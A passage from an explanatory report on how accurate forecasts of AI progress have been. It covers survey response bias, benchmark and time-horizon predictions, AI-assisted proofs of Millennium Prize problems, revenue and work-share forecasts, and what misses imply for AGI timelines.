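This correction is rough, but it is tiny compared with the 17-year gap between the two ways of asking about HLMI. Surveying six venues in 2023 instead of two also made little difference. Authors at the original venues and other authors gave dates about three months apart for HLMI and six years apart for FAOL.

These checks cover only characteristics that the team could look up. Researchers' views about AI might also affect whether they respond, and public profiles wouldn't show those views. Suppose the 85% who didn't take part would have given HLMI a 60% chance by 2047, on average, instead of 50%. The figure for everyone would then be 58.5%, and the 50% date would be four or five years earlier. If they would have given it only a 40% chance, the date would move later, and probably by more, because the curve flattens after 2047.

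AI Impacts has several reasons for thinking this kind of bias is small. Because the invitations were vague, most people had to open the survey to find out what it asked. In 2023, 492 of the 3,270 people who opened it left without answering anything. Even if all 492 left because they disliked the questions, they are too few to change the results much. When the team tried different logos and affiliations on the 2022 invitations, the response rates were similar, so people probably weren't responding because they recognised an AI safety organisation.

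Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when something like HLMI would arrive. This makes it unlikely that enthusiasts dominate the results, but it also means that most of the forecasts come from people who hadn't studied the question closely.

Critics have worried more about the survey's estimates of extinction risk than about its dates. In a discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one commenter said that if researchers who saw a high risk were three times as likely to respond as others, correcting for this would lower the share who gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from about 40% to 20%. The commenter thought so large a bias was implausible because the invitation described the survey only vaguely, but based this judgement on experience with other surveys, not on a measurement.

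A more serious gap in coverage is that staff at the leading AI companies publish less than they used to and so receive fewer survey invitations. Industry researchers who are invited are also less likely to respond. Grace and colleagues found no significant difference between the dates given by industry and academic researchers, but "industry" includes many companies that have never built a leading model. In interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers at the leading companies were less sceptical about explosive progress than academics were.

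LEAP doesn't fill this gap. Its computer scientists, economists, industry experts and policy experts differed significantly in only 32 of 408 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about 20 such differences. But when LEAP reported its first results, only 20 of its 76 industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, which is too few to show whether the staff of leading companies disagree with everyone else.

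A survey with more staff from AI companies would probably give earlier dates. Their early access to new models is an advantage, especially now that some of the best evidence of faster progress comes from unreleased systems. But people who expect powerful AI soon are also more likely to want to work at a company trying to build it, so the earlier dates would partly reflect who chose to work there.

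## How accurate have the forecasts been?

Early predictions of human-level AI have a poor record. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions going back to 1950. More than a third placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years in the future, regardless of when they were made. Experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts, and to those whose dates had already passed.

ESPAI's most recent forecast for HLMI, 18 years after the survey, falls in the same range. But the 2016 forecast was 45 years, so researchers haven't always said "in about 20 years".

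Some predictions about test scores, company revenue and the use of AI at work can now be checked, although a forecast date like 2042 can't be checked yet.

### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with what happened. The table shows the probabilities they gave to four AI results that occurred.

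| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

One low probability isn't necessarily a mistake, because unlikely things sometimes happen. The four results were also closely related, since better language models were behind all of them, so they are more like one big surprise than four. If they had been unrelated, the experts' figures would imply about a 1 in 500 chance of all four, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000.

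Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Across all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

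So the tournament doesn't show that forecasters underestimate technology in general. It also gives little reason to trust individual judgement over a simple rule, since the typical participant did no better than a formula that assumed no change or one that continued the current trend. Those formulas had an advantage because many questions, unlike those about AI scores, were about rare events or quantities that change slowly.

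### Benchmarks and time horizons

LEAP's first forecasts are more recent, but AI overtook some of them even faster. One of these was about FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours and sometimes days. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, in 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Todd, who was on the panel, reports that the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

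The test changed during that time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a revision in June 2026 that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Before then, a model could have lost points for correct answers, so the revision may explain part of the rise. In the most extreme case, where no model could score on any of the faulty problems, 40% on the old test would equal 40/58, or 69%, on the sound problems. The rise to 94% would then be much smaller, but AI would still have passed the experts' forecast for 2030 about four years early.

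Todd's forecast was 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most. Todd blames two mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell between the old trend and the new one. Todd also measured progress in percentage points instead of odds. Going from 2% to 4% is a gain of two points, but it doubles the odds of solving a problem. A similar improvement from 10% would bring the score to nearly 20%, not 12%.

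LEAP's panelists also forecast METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that AI can complete reliably. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and has an AI attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how the AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve shows an 80% success rate. An AI with an 80% time horizon of three hours succeeds about four times out of five on tasks that would take a person three hours, though the AI may finish much sooner.

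When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on April 20, 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of 2026 and thought in October that this was on track.

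The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030. Getting there from 1.5 hours takes about 2.4 doublings, so their forecast implied one about every 20 months. The first doubling came within three weeks. 2030 already seems late, although a single new model can make progress look faster than it is. The superforecasters' date of 2028 implies a doubling about every 11 months and looks easier to defend.

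### Famous open problems in mathematics

The largest miss was on a question in ESPAI's 2024 round. Todd reports that the researchers' median forecast was for AI to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven prize problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one before 2026.

AI solved another less than two years after the survey. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. An internal OpenAI system produced the proof, and OpenAI also released a version in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) covered the result the same day.

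A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed, followed on November 20. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked with Claude to produce it in 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independent programs had checked the proof.

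Almost no one expected this, even a few months ahead. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance of another Millennium problem falling by the end of 2026, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. One exception was Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his optimistic July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

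LEAP's experts did better than ESPAI's researchers, though LEAP's question was easier because substantial help from AI in solving a Millennium problem was enough. The experts' median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%.

Part of ESPAI's error may come from researchers' tendency to give later dates for specific, very hard tasks than for HLMI. In the same survey, they expected HLMI 12 years sooner. The 28-year miss therefore probably exaggerates how much they underestimated AI overall.

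### A group that was about right on benchmarks

Not everyone was too pessimistic. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted how AI would progress during 2025.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
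| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Many participants gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On each of the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of those ranges contained the result, so they had a fairly good sense of their own uncertainty.

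The FrontierMath forecast was a little lucky, because two errors nearly cancelled out. Survey answers from before OpenAI announced its o3 model were far too low, and those from afterwards were somewhat too high.

This was an unusual group of forecasters. The organiser, AI Digest, found most of them through X and its own newsletter. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. They also only had to forecast a year ahead. Even so, they did well at something that better-known panels got wrong, and one plausible reason is that they took the recent trend seriously.

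The forecasts were less accurate for dangerous abilities. OpenAI had a scale for rating the risks from its models, and survey respondents estimated the chance that each rating would rise. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for models acting autonomously, and both ratings rose. The forecast for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was only 30%, but that rating went up to "high" as well.

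### Forecasts that came too early

Some well-known predictions have failed in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of them by September 4, 2026, and only the one about an Olympiad gold medal came true. These were the other four:

- Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI would make radiologists obsolete, which the site dates to 2021
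- Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
- Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

The one-in-five success rate probably understates forecasters' accuracy, because the site picks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme. It also counts a forecast that comes true a few months late as a miss. Todd, who looked at the past 18 months, rates company leaders' forecasts much more favorably, finding that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and 18 months.

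The developments the leaders predicted took one to three times as long as they expected. There is no good reason to assume that this ratio holds over longer periods, since a forecast for next year can be based on systems already in development. Hinton's miss was also much larger than Todd's rule would allow. Radiologists do more than read scans, and a hospital can't stop employing them just because a model does well on a test. If the rule did hold over longer periods, Demis Hassabis's "two to three years" to AGI, counted from October 2026, would become two to nine years, or 2028 to 2035.

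*AI 2027* was slightly early too. According to Todd, events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the superhuman coder it predicted for early 2027 would arrive between mid-2027 and early 2028. Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, although its early date for AGI made it look like one of the most extreme.

### Revenue, work and growth

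Forecasts of AI's effects on society are harder to judge, because fewer have reached their target dates and some of the data are poor. "Annualised" revenue in the table is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.

| What forecasters predicted | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion (2025 survey) | $30.4 billion |
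| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |
| Share of work done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem, 2025 | 2% (2025 survey) | About 0.6% |
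| Effect on GDP and employment by late 2026 | Not large (most forecasters) | Not large |

Revenue is the clearest case of underestimation, since even people who expected HLMI by 2030 were off by nearly half. This was partly because the 2025 survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the companies were earning about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI points out that this doesn't explain the whole error, because many participants assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from the correct figure. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold. Todd may have overcorrected, with a median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026.

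The figure for work seems to show the same thing, but the data are less clear. LEAP told its panelists that generative AI assisted 2% of American work hours in late 2024. A later version of the same research gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. A forecaster who started from 2% and predicted 4% expected that share to double. If the true starting point was 4.1%, and the 5.7% is measured in the same way, the share grew by only about 40%. Forecasters would then have underestimated the level but overestimated the growth.

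The median expert on the panel expected AI to assist 18% of work hours by 2030. The share was 5.7% at the end of 2025 and would reach 18% with moderate growth of about 26% a year.

Most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't have a large effect on GDP or employment by now. But this was an easy prediction. Todd made it in 2025 while arguing there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and someone who expected AI to stall would have made it too. The small effect on GDP is also consistent with the surprise about revenue. Sales of $100 billion a year equal only about 0.3% of American GDP, so AI companies can double their revenue several times before it has much direct effect on national growth.

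### Do errors about milestones carry over to AGI?

Suppose that in 2025 a forecaster expected some milestone in 2030 and AGI in 2050, and the milestone then arrives in 2026. There are at least three ways to revise the date for AGI:

- If the work remaining after the milestone will still take 20 years, AGI moves to 2046.
- If all progress is five times as fast as the forecaster thought, the original 25 years shrink to five, and AGI moves to 2030.
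- If the milestone turned out to have little to do with AGI, the date stays at 2050.

A wrong benchmark forecast can therefore justify changing an AI timeline by 20 years or not at all, depending on why the forecast was wrong.

Mathematics gives some support to the second reading. Todd had expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and making new discoveries. In this field at least, rapid progress on a benchmark was followed almost immediately by rapid progress on real research. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that AI has helped solve hundreds of long-standing open problems since September 2026.

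But mathematics is unusual, because a computer can check whether a proof is right. Understanding AI suggests that the skills a model needs to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not help much outside abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming, and that the same model might still struggle to plan a wedding. Few of the forecasts that have come due are about tasks like that, where success is hard to measure. If AI learns such tasks much more slowly, researchers could have been roughly right about HLMI even if they were wildly wrong about mathematics.

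AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that the 2025 survey's accuracy on benchmarks would "naively" suggest that AI is on course for HLMI in 2030, the participants' median date. But participants who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it by then. Their average scores were 0.059 and −0.014 respectively, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large 39% of the time.

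This result is weaker evidence against early dates than it first appears. About 90% of the participants expected HLMI by 2040, so it mostly compares people who expected HLMI very soon with people who expected it fairly soon, and can't show how someone with a date of 2070 would have done.

In comparisons between larger groups, the more accurate forecasters don't consistently expect AGI sooner. In the 2022 tournament, the experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI and also gave AGI a higher chance of arriving early. They put the probability that Nick Bostrom would affirm AGI's existence by 2030 at 9%, while the superforecasters put it at 1%. Todd finds that experts on the LEAP panel have again been more accurate than superforecasters on recent AI progress. But the superforecasters on that panel give an earlier median date for AGI, 2047 compared with the experts' 2050.

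Forecasters' accuracy so far is also little help in judging who is right about the most extreme outcomes. In the tournament, participants' scores on the settled questions were almost uncorrelated with their estimates of the risk of human extinction.

These comparisons rest on a short record. Only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have known answers, and only some of those were about AI. Most of the other results come from 2025 and 2026, when one fast trend pushed many measures up together. Anyone who guessed that the trend would continue got several questions right at once, which looks like more skill than it is, and could do badly on all of them if the trend broke.

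Forecasts of transformation have the least evidence to check them against. Revenue and working hours show that people are buying and using AI, but neither is close to a measure of a change like the industrial revolution. The tournament's next questions will be settled in 2030. Besides the one about Bostrom, they cover the share of American GDP that comes from software and information services, and the share of people in rich countries who have a job or are looking for one.
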